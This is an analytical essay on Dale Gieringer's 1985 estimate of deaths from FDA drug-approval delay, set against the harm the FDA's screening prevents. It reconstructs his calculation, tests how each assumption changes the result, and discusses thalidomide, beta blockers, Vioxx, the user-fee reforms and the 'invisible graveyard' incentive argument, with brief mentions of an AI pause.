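# Gieringer's 1985 estimate of deaths from FDA delay and its use in weighing an AI pause

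## How Gieringer counted the lives lost and saved by drug approval

In the United States, no company may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe and effective. Patients who would benefit from a good drug go without it during the review. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, estimated that this delay causes 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, and that the FDA's screening prevents about 5,000 deaths and disabling injuries per decade, or 10,000 in a worst case.

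Gieringer's paper appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as part of a long debate over whether drug regulation kills more people than it saves. Similar reasoning has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence, where a pause in development would allow more time for safety work but delay any medical and other benefits.

### The law before and after thalidomide

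Until 1938, American law did little more than forbid adulterated and mislabeled drugs. Then a toxic preparation called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, and Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made the FDA responsible for clearing new drugs as safe. *Compassion vs Control*, Gieringer's 1986 follow-up paper on experimental treatments, recounts this history. The FDA cleared drugs largely by not objecting to them. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, if the agency did not reject an application within six months, the drug passed automatically within the next sixty days.

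Thalidomide ended that arrangement. It was a West German sleeping pill that doctors in dozens of countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects. The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, and the drug never went on sale there. But the company had already given 2.5 million tablets to American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in loosely run "trials". Tantibanchachai counts at least 207 pregnant women among them, 17 of whom reported babies with deformities. Edgar and Rothman (1990), in *New Rules for New Drugs*, give 624 pregnancies. The company and its doctors kept poor records, so the true number is probably lost.

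Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been campaigning against high drug prices with modest success, used the thalidomide scandal to push through the Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962. Under the new law, a drug could go on sale only after the FDA approved it, whereas before it could be sold if the FDA did not object. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, and other new requirements included controls over clinical trials (FDA 2006). Edgar and Rothman point out that efficacy had not been an issue with thalidomide.

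By Gieringer's figures, the number of innovative drugs the FDA approved then fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. Critics also noticed that drugs were reaching patients abroad months or years earlier than in the United States, and called this the drug lag. The official evidence came from *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress. For 14 important drugs, it puts the average approval time at 23 months in the United States, compared with 12 in Switzerland, 5 in the United Kingdom and 28 in Sweden. The health department, which oversaw the FDA, objected that the sample favored drugs that other countries had approved first. It added that a long review is not evidence of undue delay, and that the auditors had not considered the health risks of a faster review. GAO answered that it had studied only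 the speed of the process.

The economist Sam Peltzman had already estimated the 1962 law's costs and benefits in dollars. As Mulligan (2021) explains in *Peltzman Revisited*, Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, then compared the value consumers lost by missing out on useful drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of about 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. Gieringer reports Peltzman's figures as $350–450 million in costs and $100 million in benefits.

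Gieringer accepted the direction of this result but thought the method was weak. Peltzman blamed the whole drop on the amendments, although it began some months before they took effect and other countries saw a similar drop. He also inferred the value of drugs from manufacturers' earnings, which are a poor guide to health benefits, since worthless patent medicines once sold extremely well. Counting lives would avoid both the reliance on sales figures and the difficulty of putting a price on a life.

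### The cost of a year's delay

To estimate the lives lost, Gieringer measured how far US death rates fell between 1950 and 1977 for eleven conditions in which new drugs had plausibly helped, then estimated how much of each fall was due to the drugs. No direct data existed for most of the conditions, so Gieringer asked physicians and pharmacologists for percentages, subtracted any decline that was already under way before the drugs arrived, and lowered the figures where the experts disagreed. Gieringer called the results "best guess" estimates.

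High blood pressure and stroke together account for 39 of the 50 deaths per 100,000 in the low total and 72 of the 102 in the high one. Gieringer could check the estimate for stroke against surveys of drug use. People with high blood pressure accounted for about 85 percent of strokes, and treatment cut their risk to a third or a quarter, so treating all of them would have prevented roughly 60 percent of stroke deaths. Between 25 and 40 percent of them came under treatment after 1960. That implies a fall in stroke deaths of 15 to 24 percent, or 20 to 33 per 100,000, which is exactly the range Gieringer had entered for those years. The entry may therefore have come from this calculation, in which case the calculation is not an independent check. It still gives the largest item in the count more support than expert opinion alone.

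Across all eleven conditions, Gieringer credited new drugs with lowering annual mortality by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people over the 27 years. The range is 43 to 88 without tuberculosis, which Gieringer treated as optional because the decisive drugs against it had arrived just before 1950.

A simple rule turns these rates into a cost of delay. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year and arrives one year late, the delay costs 1,000 lives. Applied to the whole stream of new drugs, the rule means that a one-year delay pushes every later gain back by a year. Gieringer prints the result without the working, but a reconstruction is easy:

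- A fall of 50 per 100,000 over 27 years is about 1.85 per 100,000 for each year of progress. With all drugs a year late, the death rate in any given year would be higher by that amount.
- Over a decade this makes 50 ÷ 27 × 10, or 18.5 extra deaths per 100,000 people.
- A population of about 200 million contains 2,000 groups of 100,000, and 18.5 × 2,000 is 37,000 deaths.

The paper does not state its population figure, but 200 million reproduces all of its results. For each year of delay, these are 76,000 lives per decade in the high estimate and 32,000 to 65,000 without tuberculosis.

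Gieringer's last step was to apply an actual delay. After FDA reforms around 1980, reported average approval times for important drugs ranged from 8 to 19 months. Multiplying the lowest and highest mortality figures by these two delays gives the published numbers.

| Lives lost per decade (reconstruction) | 8-month approval | 19-month approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low mortality estimate, without tuberculosis (32,000 per year of delay) | 21,000 | 51,000 |
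| High mortality estimate, with tuberculosis (76,000 per year of delay) | 51,000 | 120,000 |

The low end of the range, 21,000, assumes the short delay and the cautious view of what drugs achieve. The high end, 120,000, assumes the long delay and the generous view. Changing either assumption from low to high multiplies the estimate by about 2.4. The figure 51,000 appears twice in the table by coincidence.

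### The beta blocker case

Gieringer acknowledged that most of the drugs behind these mortality figures had reached the market before 1962, when FDA reviews were short. His range was a projection from past progress rather than a count of observed deaths. He therefore looked for a case in which an actual delay had clearly done harm, and found one in beta blockers, a class of heart drugs.

The FDA approved the first beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. (GAO gives a lag of more than seven years for propranolol, apparently because it used a later approval for high blood pressure.) In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, for the new purpose of preventing second heart attacks. The trial that supported this use had come out seven months earlier, and the FDA estimated that the treatment could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate,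 the seven months would account for about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths, during a review that the agency regarded as fast.

Gieringer then lengthened the delay by counting from 1974, when the pharmacologist William Wardell had already noted clinical evidence for the same benefit. Seven years at 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year gives some 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, several times the toll of thalidomide and the other major drug disasters. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* quotes a higher estimate from Louis Lasagna, who directed a center for the study of drug development at Tufts University. He estimated that the seven-year delay led to 119,000 deaths, which implies 17,000 a year.

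The seven-month figure is much more reliable than the seven-year one because it starts from a published trial and measures the time the FDA took. The seven-year figure starts from early signs of benefit and assumes that doctors would have acted on them immediately and on a full scale. Propranolol was in American pharmacies the whole time, and the law allowed doctors to prescribe it after a heart attack. Gieringer conceded this in a footnote and answered that physicians are usually reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. The benefit of beta blockers after a heart attack also looks smaller in today's patients. *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026) describes one recent trial with no significant effect and another, of 5,574 patients, in which 14.2 percent of those on beta blockers died or had a new cardiovascular event, compared with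 16.3 percent of the others. Care after a heart attack has changed so much since the 1970s that these trials cannot show how many people timolol would have saved then.

### The accidents avoided

To estimate the benefits of drug approval, Gieringer collected reported accidents with new drugs worldwide between 1950 and 1980 that had caused about 100 or more deaths or disabling injuries. Three disasters, all outside the United States, make up most of the total. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 casualties. Asthma inhalers with an unusually concentrated dose of isoproterenol killed about 3,500 children in Britain and some other countries. In Japan, the diarrhea drug clioquinol caused a nerve disease that left thousands of people crippled or blind, and about 500 died.

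Gieringer thought an FDA-style review would probably have prevented the harm from clioquinol. The FDA had ended over-the-counter sales of the drug in 1961, nine years before Japan banned it, though it had never put clioquinol through a modern approval. The isoproterenol deaths came from overuse at home and never showed up in a clinic, so testing before sale would likely have missed them. In any case, the manufacturer never submitted the dangerous inhaler to the FDA.

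That leaves thalidomide as the one major disaster the FDA itself averted, and Gieringer considered the success largely luck. Later researchers failed to find the drug's effects in 13 of 22 animal experiments, including those with the most common laboratory species. If the FDA had simply ordered more laboratory studies, it might well have approved the drug. News from Europe saved American families, and that news existed only because European regulators had been less careful. Gieringer argued that if every country had waited as the FDA did, the disaster might have happened in the United States.

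The record of Kelsey's review supports part of this. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she did not know in the fall of 1960 that the number of damaged babies was rising in Europe. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* attributes her refusal to inadequate evidence, while Edgar and Rothman attribute it to reports of nerve damage in adults. But Kelsey had also noticed that the company recommended the drug for morning sickness, and Tantibanchachai notes that she asked for proof of its safety in pregnancy. She was right to ask, even if the animal tests of the day might have given the wrong answer. Kelsey delayed approval because she would not accept poor data, though what came to light during the delay was a matter of luck.

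Gieringer turned the accidents into a rate by comparing countries. Over the thirty years, they caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries worldwide, including roughly 1,000 of each in the United States. At the casualty rate of other developed nations, the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries. Spread evenly, those 9,000 casualties come to 3,000 per decade. Gieringer instead treated them as one thalidomide-sized disaster every two or three decades and settled on 5,000 per decade, which is consistent with 10,000 casualties every twenty years. Gieringer does not explain how the worst case of 10,000 per decade was derived. It may come from Peltzman's highest estimate of the casualties thalidomide would have caused in the United States, 19,000, spread over two decades.

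The totals favor faster approval by a wide margin. The pairing most favorable to the FDA is 21,000 lives lost against 10,000 casualties avoided, a ratio of about 2 to 1, and the least favorable gives 24 to 1. The units differ, since the losses are all deaths while most of the avoided casualties are injuries. The baselines also differ. Gieringer estimated the lives lost to delay by comparison with instant approval, but the casualties avoided by screening by comparison with the looser screening of other countries.

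### Warnings in place of approval

Gieringer thought the FDA needed to do more than work faster. Quicker approval raises the risk of accidents, as the agency learned in 1982 with Oraflex, an arthritis drug that went through a fast-track review and killed 11 Americans before it left the market. Gieringer thought the deeper problem was that one yes-or-no decision binds everybody, although patients differ in their bodies and in the risks they are willing to take. Gieringer proposed a system of "informed choice", which would let companies sell unapproved drugs labeled "NOT FDA APPROVED". Patients would get written warnings and grades of safety and efficacy instead of a single verdict, and would sign acknowledgments for the riskiest products. Closer monitoring after sale would catch hazards that testing had missed.

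Gieringer also used the list of accidents to argue that warnings could have protected people about as well as a ban, since most serious reactions had followed heavy or prolonged use, or had struck groups such as children and pregnant women. A standing caution against untested drugs in pregnancy would have greatly reduced the toll of thalidomide, even if nobody had known of the specific danger. The argument depends on people bearing the risks they choose to take, and Gieringer allowed for exceptions. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, so some restriction on them might remain necessary, as it might for addictive drugs. The proposal was radical. Five years later, Edgar and Rothman wrote that no critic of the drug lag wanted to leave consumers to choose among untested drugs, although Gieringer had wanted almost exactly that.

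Gieringer was more careful about the numbers than many of the people who have quoted them. He warned that the central rule probably overstates the harm from delay, because a drug's benefits do not always begin when it is approved. Pills for high blood pressure, the largest source of gains in the count, were not widely used until a public education campaign more than a decade after their approval. A cautious review may also make patients and doctors more willing to use a drug once it arrives. On the other hand, the count understates the harm by leaving out nonfatal strokes and other illness short of death, cancer chemotherapy, and every drug that regulation kept off the market altogether. Gieringer did not try to calculate the net effect of these factors, and he claimed only an order of magnitude for the total lives lost to regulation, "tens of thousands of lives per decade".

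## Which parts of the estimate hold up

Gieringer's range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade comes from a few multiplications, so it is easy to test how much each assumption affects the result. The range should be compared with his estimate of the casualties that FDA screening prevents, which is 5,000 per decade, or 10,000 at worst. Some objections that sound damaging barely change the result, but one that Gieringer raised and did not pursue nearly eliminates the lower end of the range.

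### How much of the fall in deaths was due to drugs

Between 1950 and 1977, annual deaths from high blood pressure fell from 74.8 to 24.0 per 100,000 Americans, and deaths from stroke fell from 142 to 84. Gieringer's figures for new drugs amount to 31 to 65 percent of the fall for high blood pressure and 40 to 67 percent for stroke. He based them mostly on what experts told him, and experts can easily credit a drug with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

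The experts agreed most closely about the conditions where they thought drugs had helped most. Gieringer also cites N. O. Borhani, who attributed at least 40 percent of the decline in deaths from high blood pressure to better treatment, a figure within Gieringer's own range. Even if drugs had only half the effect Gieringer estimated, the range would be about 11,000 to 60,000 lives per decade, and its low end would still be slightly above his worst case for accidents.

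### When a drug's benefits begin

Gieringer's rule that a year's delay loses a year's benefits is harder to defend. In 1960–62, only 11.9 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, although drugs for it had been coming onto the market since the 1950s. The figure reached 45 percent or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. If the drugs had come a year earlier, the campaign might still have started when it did.

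Patients can also benefit before the FDA approves a use, because doctors may prescribe a drug already on sale for unapproved uses. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a critique of the agency by the economists Klein and Tabarrok, cites a finding that such uses appeared in the standard drug reference an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognized them. Klein and Tabarrok present this as evidence that the medical profession can judge drugs without the FDA. It also means that an approval date can be a poor guide to when patients start to benefit.

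The estimate depends heavily on blood pressure. High blood pressure and stroke account for 39 of the 43 deaths per 100,000 in Gieringer's cautious total, which excludes tuberculosis. If approval dates made no difference to these two conditions, the range for all the other drugs would be about 2,000 to 35,000 lives per decade, and the low end would be below even his ordinary estimate of the casualties avoided.

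That is too extreme, since doctors cannot prescribe a drug that nobody may sell, and earlier approval would have given them experience with it sooner. Gieringer also blamed the FDA for part of the slow uptake. For many years it approved these drugs only for severe high blood pressure, and companies could not advertise them for milder cases, where they later proved useful. In the low estimate, delay causes more than 5,000 deaths per decade if about a sixth of the blood pressure gains depended on the approval date, and more than 10,000 if about two-fifths did. The smaller share is easy to believe, and the larger one is plausible, though Gieringer gives no evidence for the larger one.

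The rule works better for a product that people want immediately. Mulligan applies it to COVID-19 vaccines, reasoning that a delay in approval pushes back each stage of manufacturing and distribution by about the same amount.

### Old drugs and later delays

Most of the drugs Gieringer counted predate the 1962 law, so he was assuming that later drugs would save lives at the same rate. He had some reason to, since cimetidine for ulcers and cyclosporine for transplants had recently arrived, and he calculated that a 10 percent cut in cancer deaths would save 35,000 lives a year. But that cut was only hoped for, and much of the earlier gain came from antibiotics and blood pressure pills, which could only be introduced once.

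The delay has also become shorter. Under a 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay the FDA fees and the agency commits to deadlines. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law. By 2008 the FDA was promising a decision on 90 percent of new drug applications within 10 months, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

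Europe no longer approves drugs faster than the United States, as it did when Gieringer was writing. Klein and Tabarrok say that the FDA clearly lagged behind Britain, France, Spain and Germany from about 1970 to 1993, but they also cite research from 1999 suggesting that the lag was disappearing. In recent years the FDA has generally finished its reviews sooner than the European Medicines Agency. A review of 8 to 10 months still leads to more deaths than instant approval would, if the rest of Gieringer's reasoning is right, but it is no longer a sign that the United States is slower than its peers.

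### The mismatched baselines

Gieringer compared FDA delay with instant approval, but he compared drug accidents under the FDA with those in countries with looser rules. Klein and Tabarrok describe his whole comparison as one between the FDA and foreign systems, which is true only of the accidents.

Counting only the extra time the FDA took puts both sides on the same basis. A 1980 GAO audit found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster. Multiplying the low estimate of 32,000 deaths for a one-year delay by 0.5, and the high estimate of 76,000 by 1.5, gives a range of 16,000 to 114,000. This is close to the published range, so the mismatch hardly matters for the FDA of the 1970s.

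The choice of comparison country matters more after the reforms of the early 1980s. GAO measured the gap between American and foreign approval times when the FDA took 23 months on average to approve important drugs. At the later average of 19 months, the gap would have shrunk to between 2 and 14 months, depending on the country, which gives about 5,000 to 89,000 deaths from delay. At 8 months, the FDA would have been only 3 months behind Britain, which gives 8,000 to 19,000 deaths, but faster than Switzerland, which gives none.

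| Assumption changed | Lives lost per decade |
|---|---|
| None (Gieringer's published range) | 21,000–120,000 |
| Drugs get half the credit for lower mortality | 11,000–60,000 |
| Delay counted only against faster foreign regulators, about 1980 | 16,000–114,000 |
| Same, with US approval at 19 months | 5,000–89,000 |
| Same, with US approval at 8 months | 0–19,000 |
| Approval dates make no difference to high blood pressure and stroke | 2,000–35,000 |

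### What the accident count leaves out

The estimate of casualties avoided depends on three disasters, which is very little data for a rate. If all three had reached the United States, thalidomide would have caused 10,000 to 19,000 casualties and the isoproterenol inhalers about 8,000, by Gieringer's own figures. The clioquinol disaster would have been twice the size of Japan's, with about 12,000 serious casualties. The total would have been 30,000 to 39,000 over thirty years, or 10,000 to 13,000 per decade. His worst case of 10,000 per decade is therefore about right for a country that suffers every known disaster, including one that he thought no review would have caught.

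Klein and Tabarrok also note that the estimate compares lives on one side with casualties, which include nonfatal injuries, on the other. If the United States had matched the record of other developed countries, about 1,000 more people would have died over thirty years, or some 330 per decade. Counting only deaths would make the FDA look far worse, but only because it would leave out injuries such as those of children born without limbs.

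A more serious problem is that accident reports don't count the harm that regulation deters. A company that has to justify a drug to the FDA may abandon a dangerous one in the laboratory, so it harms nobody in any country. Since most large companies want to sell in the United States, the FDA may have protected foreign patients as well, which would make the foreign accident rate too low a baseline. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be large.

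Approval also keeps useless drugs off the market, but some evidence suggests that this benefit was small. Mulligan recounts Peltzman's finding that drugs the American Medical Association had judged ineffective made up a somewhat larger share of sales after the 1962 law than before it. New drugs as a whole also held their sales no better than before. This evidence is weak because sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works, as Gieringer had complained about Peltzman's other results. The trials that the law requires also help doctors learn which drugs to use. Gieringer's best example depends on this, because a controlled trial was needed to show that timolol saved lives after a heart attack.

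Critics of the FDA reply that its caution added little safety. Klein and Tabarrok cite a comparison in which about 3 percent of approved drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons in the United States, 3 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Britain, although both European countries had approved more drugs. But this means that Spain and Britain withdrew more drugs in total, and the number of withdrawals doesn't measure how many people each drug hurt.

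The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to separate beneficial drugs that were delayed from dangerous ones. William Wardell, the pharmacologist whose early evidence on beta blockers Gieringer used, estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer also lists it among drug accidents, with about 1,000 British injury claims, 100 of them severe. Doctors discovered the side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use, far more than any trial before approval could have provided. If Wardell was right about the benefits, they outweighed the injuries, but a regulator that approved practolol would still have faced a scandal.

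Gieringer's estimate of the harm from delay also leaves out illness short of death and, as Klein and Tabarrok stress, drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much or took too long. Gieringer cites Steven Wiggins, who used data from the 1970s to argue that regulation had cut the number of new drugs by 60 percent. In *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA reviews took longer. So even a review that doesn't delay any particular patient's treatment very long can affect which treatments exist ten years later. The number of resulting deaths is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the missing drugs would have done.

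### What happened when reviews became faster

The FDA sped up after the 1992 law, so researchers could study the effects of faster review at the same agency, which Gieringer could not do. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the harm at 56,000 life-years at most, a deliberately high figure based on drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. The gains were still three to five times as large.

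This agrees with Gieringer about the direction of the effect, but the researchers estimated the gains by converting economic benefits to consumers and producers into life-years, not by counting patients who lived longer. The result therefore depends on the market value of drugs, the kind of evidence Gieringer had wanted to avoid.

Their figure for harm is also in doubt because of one drug, Vioxx. Merck sold this arthritis painkiller from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because it caused heart attacks. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the published version of the user-fee study, attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, based on reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. In 2005, David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues had already reached a much higher number. They compared patients of a large Californian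 health plan who took Vioxx with others who took different painkillers, then scaled up the extra risk to all American prescriptions, which gave 88,000 to 140,000 additional heart attacks. If 44 percent were fatal, the rate they used, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people.

At 16 years of life lost per death, the lower figure comes to more than 600,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from the user-fee law. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. Such an estimate is less reliable than a count of death certificates, but voluntary reports are bound to miss most deaths of this kind, because a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis does not look like a drug reaction.

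Gieringer's list of accidents has the same weakness. It comes from press and journal reports, which will include thousands of babies born with missing limbs but may miss a small increase in a common disease. He may therefore have greatly underestimated the harm that new drugs do. That doesn't mean he underestimated the FDA's benefits as much, since the agency reviewed and approved Vioxx, and nobody has shown that a few more months of review would have changed its decision.

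Vioxx was one of several troubled drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved close to a deadline with other drugs approved since the user-fee law. KFF Health News reports that, after corrections, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of the 226 other drugs. The uncorrected figures were 14 and 3 percent. Each percentage represents only about a dozen drugs, so a few errors in the data can change the comparison noticeably.

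Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same link in a later analysis. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that it was neither robust nor statistically significant once they cleaned the data and allowed for other differences between the drugs. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Drugs still under review near the deadline may be the difficult cases, and these might cause more safety problems whatever the agency did.

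Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly get around this by looking at when drugs are approved. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and the drugs approved at these times are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. There is no obvious reason for riskier drugs to be ready at these times, so the most likely explanation is that regulators hurry to finish reviews. That is a reason to worry about rushed decisions, but a short review isn't necessarily rushed, because an agency with more staff can work faster without rushing.

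### Estimates in trillions

More recent estimates of the harm from delay are far larger than Gieringer's and mostly in dollars. Mulligan considers a hypothetical six-month delay to COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. If COVID-19 kills 500,000 people a year and a vaccine prevents 90 percent of those deaths, the delay causes 225,000 deaths, about twice Gieringer's high estimate for an entire decade. Mulligan values each life at $2.1 million, a figure he lowered to reflect the age and health of those who died, so the loss is $0.47 trillion. It rises to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion if he also counts the work, schooling and social life that people gave up to avoid infection. The six months are an assumption, and readers can scale the results for a longer or shorter delay.

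Mulligan's other test concerns generic drugs. The FDA has already judged their active ingredients effective, so delaying them does little to protect patients from useless medicine. After the agency made it easier in 2017 for generics to enter the market, monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73. Mulligan calculates that consumers gained more from the competition than they lost through weaker incentives to invent new drugs. This supports Peltzman's view that barriers to entry are expensive, but it offers little guidance on how to review a drug that nobody has used before.

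The largest figure comes from a 2026 report by the economist Tomas Philipson, a co-author of the user-fee study. Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group that campaigns for faster approval, sponsored the report. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* says that cutting one year from the approval process would create more than $10 trillion in economic value. In *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, Philipson (2026) writes that cutting one to six years would yield $10 trillion to $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* gives a wider range from the same report, $4 trillion to $61 trillion.

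Much of the $10 trillion figure comes from an assumption that medical products are worth about 15 times their price to the people who use them. It also covers a different delay. Gieringer counted the 8 to 19 months in which the FDA reviewed a finished application, while Philipson counts the whole decade-long process, most of which is spent on trials of whether the drug works. A faster review would not reduce what is known about a drug, but shorter trials might, and a drug's value depends partly on knowing what it does. The $10 trillion figure therefore should not be read as updating or confirming Gieringer's estimate.

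### Direction, size and ratio

Gieringer was probably right that FDA delay in the 1960s and 1970s caused more deaths than extra strictness prevented. That conclusion still holds when the credit given to drugs is halved and when a consistent baseline is used. It fails if blood pressure treatment would have spread at much the same pace whatever the approval date, or if the FDA deterred far more harm than accident reports can show. His order of magnitude is less certain. Tens of thousands of lives per decade is a reasonable estimate for that period, but several thousand is also possible, and neither figure can be applied to today's faster agency without a new calculation.

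The ratios, from 2 to 1 up to 24 to 1, are very unreliable. Both sides of each ratio depend on rare events, so one harmful drug like Vioxx or one late vaccine could overturn them. Even a reliable ratio would count only the lives the FDA saved by being stricter than other rich countries. It could not show how many people would have died if the United States had let companies sell drugs without any approval.

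## Why deaths from delay go uncounted, in drug approval and in AI approval

Many critics of the FDA rely less on estimates like Gieringer's than on an argument about incentives. Reporters can interview the victims of a harmful drug that officials approved, but people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them, and neither do their families. Critics call these unidentified dead the invisible graveyard. Gieringer tried to count them, while the incentive argument is about why regulators would let their number grow, so a reader can accept it without accepting any particular count.

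The complaint that deaths from delay go unnoticed is older than the phrase "invisible graveyard". Gieringer wrote in 1985 that the victims of the drug lag were "largely anonymous", and he cited the economist Milton Friedman, who had discussed the problem in 1980. Another economist, Walter Williams, wrote a 2010 column called "Invisible Victims", which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints in part. Alex Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that when the FDA fails to approve a good drug, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard", though he may not have coined the phrase. Williams later used it in The Daily Signal for the heart patients who died while the FDA held up beta blockers.

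### The argument step by step

Klein and Tabarrok give a full version in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*. They borrow two terms from statistics. A Type 1 error is approving a drug that turns out to be harmful, and a Type 2 error is rejecting or delaying a drug that would have done good. The argument then has four steps:

1. People can identify the victims of a Type 1 error, but not the victims of a Type 2 error.
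2. The press and Congress therefore blame officials for Type 1 errors and overlook Type 2 errors.
3. Officials protect their careers by delaying too many good drugs.
4. Drug approval therefore costs more lives than it saves.

Klein and Tabarrok are careful about the last step, and write only that FDA policy "can be very harmful overall".

Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller recalls that his supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

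In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt made a similar complaint about Congress. He said he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals had been too frequent to count. He added, "The message to FDA staff could not be clearer." The passage appears in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*.

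For example, U.S. Senate staff told the FDA that a hearing in August of that year would be about the drug lag, and Schmidt prepared testimony on it. But the day before he appeared, FDA employees testified that their superiors had harassed them for making decisions against the drug companies' interests, and Senator Edward Kennedy questioned him about that instead. One of the disputed drugs was the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA had approved in September 1973 for angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease. A House subcommittee had since held hearings on whether the trials justified the approval. Meanwhile, a cardiologist had attacked the FDA in the American Medical Association's journal for keeping blood pressure drugs, including propranolol, off the market. Schmidt pointed out that the two groups of critics were talking about the same drugs.

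The drug industry's witnesses told the senators about deaths from delay eleven years before Gieringer's paper, but they gave no figures. They said a one-year delay in polio vaccines or blood pressure drugs would probably have caused more deaths than all the accidents with experimental drugs in the United States over the previous hundred years.

### When people notice delay

Schmidt's remark was out of date within five years, because Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979. The FDA responded with a fast track for important drugs. According to Gieringer, this and later reforms cut approval times for those drugs by as much as 40 percent.

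AIDS then made the victims of delay visible to everyone. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside FDA headquarters to demand experimental treatments. Klein and Tabarrok treat AIDS as a rare exception because the patients were so well organized and vocal, but other patients have organized too. In 2002 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that organized patient groups had sped up FDA reviews. Individual patients can also speak out. Seliger (2023), in *If you’re involved in drug development and have first-hand knowledge*, blamed the FDA's slowness while he was dying of cancer. He added that people who worked in drug development knew the harm from delay best but feared retaliation for saying so publicly.

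Members of Congress now criticize the FDA for rejecting drugs. Senators have complained about inconsistent reviews and nearly two dozen refusals of treatments for rare diseases (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA’s handling of rare disease therapies criticized in Senate hearing*). At a House hearing, a Republican congressman complained of "bungled drug reviews", and the health secretary had to defend the rejection of a melanoma drug (BioSpace, *RFK Jr. defends Makary, claims pharma ‘owns’ Congress and media*).

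The FDA also still gets into trouble for approving drugs. Congress investigated its decision to approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite questionable evidence that it worked (Pharmaceutical Executive, *Congressional Probe of Alzheimer’s Drug Hits FDA Interactions with Industry*). The agency has not always leaned towards caution. It has defended several controversial approvals partly on the ground that they would encourage innovation, as Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) point out in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*.

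So officials no longer hear only about the drugs they approve. Their incentives may still be badly distorted, because pressure from patients favors drugs for diseases with strong patient groups. Miller warned in an essay for the Hoover Institution that drugs with a greater effect on public health might get less attention if nobody campaigned for them. People who might have benefited from a drug that no company developed have no drug to campaign for.

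### Invisible victims of approval

Some victims of a Type 1 error are as hard to identify as the victims of delay. Nobody can tell which patients who had heart attacks while taking Vioxx would have stayed well without it, so researchers had to estimate how many heart attacks the drug caused, much as Gieringer estimated deaths from delay.

Klein and Tabarrok claim that Type 1 errors (approving a bad drug) correct themselves, while Type 2 errors (keeping a good drug off the market) do not. They argue that a bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and a medical review, but the absence of a good drug causes no such reaction. Tabarrok adds that doctors continue to collect evidence about a drug after its approval, but this usually stops if the drug is rejected. The argument has some merit, and it is a reason to accept a few more Type 1 errors. But correction can be slow, as with Vioxx, which stayed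 on sale for five years, and it comes too late for the people a drug has already killed.

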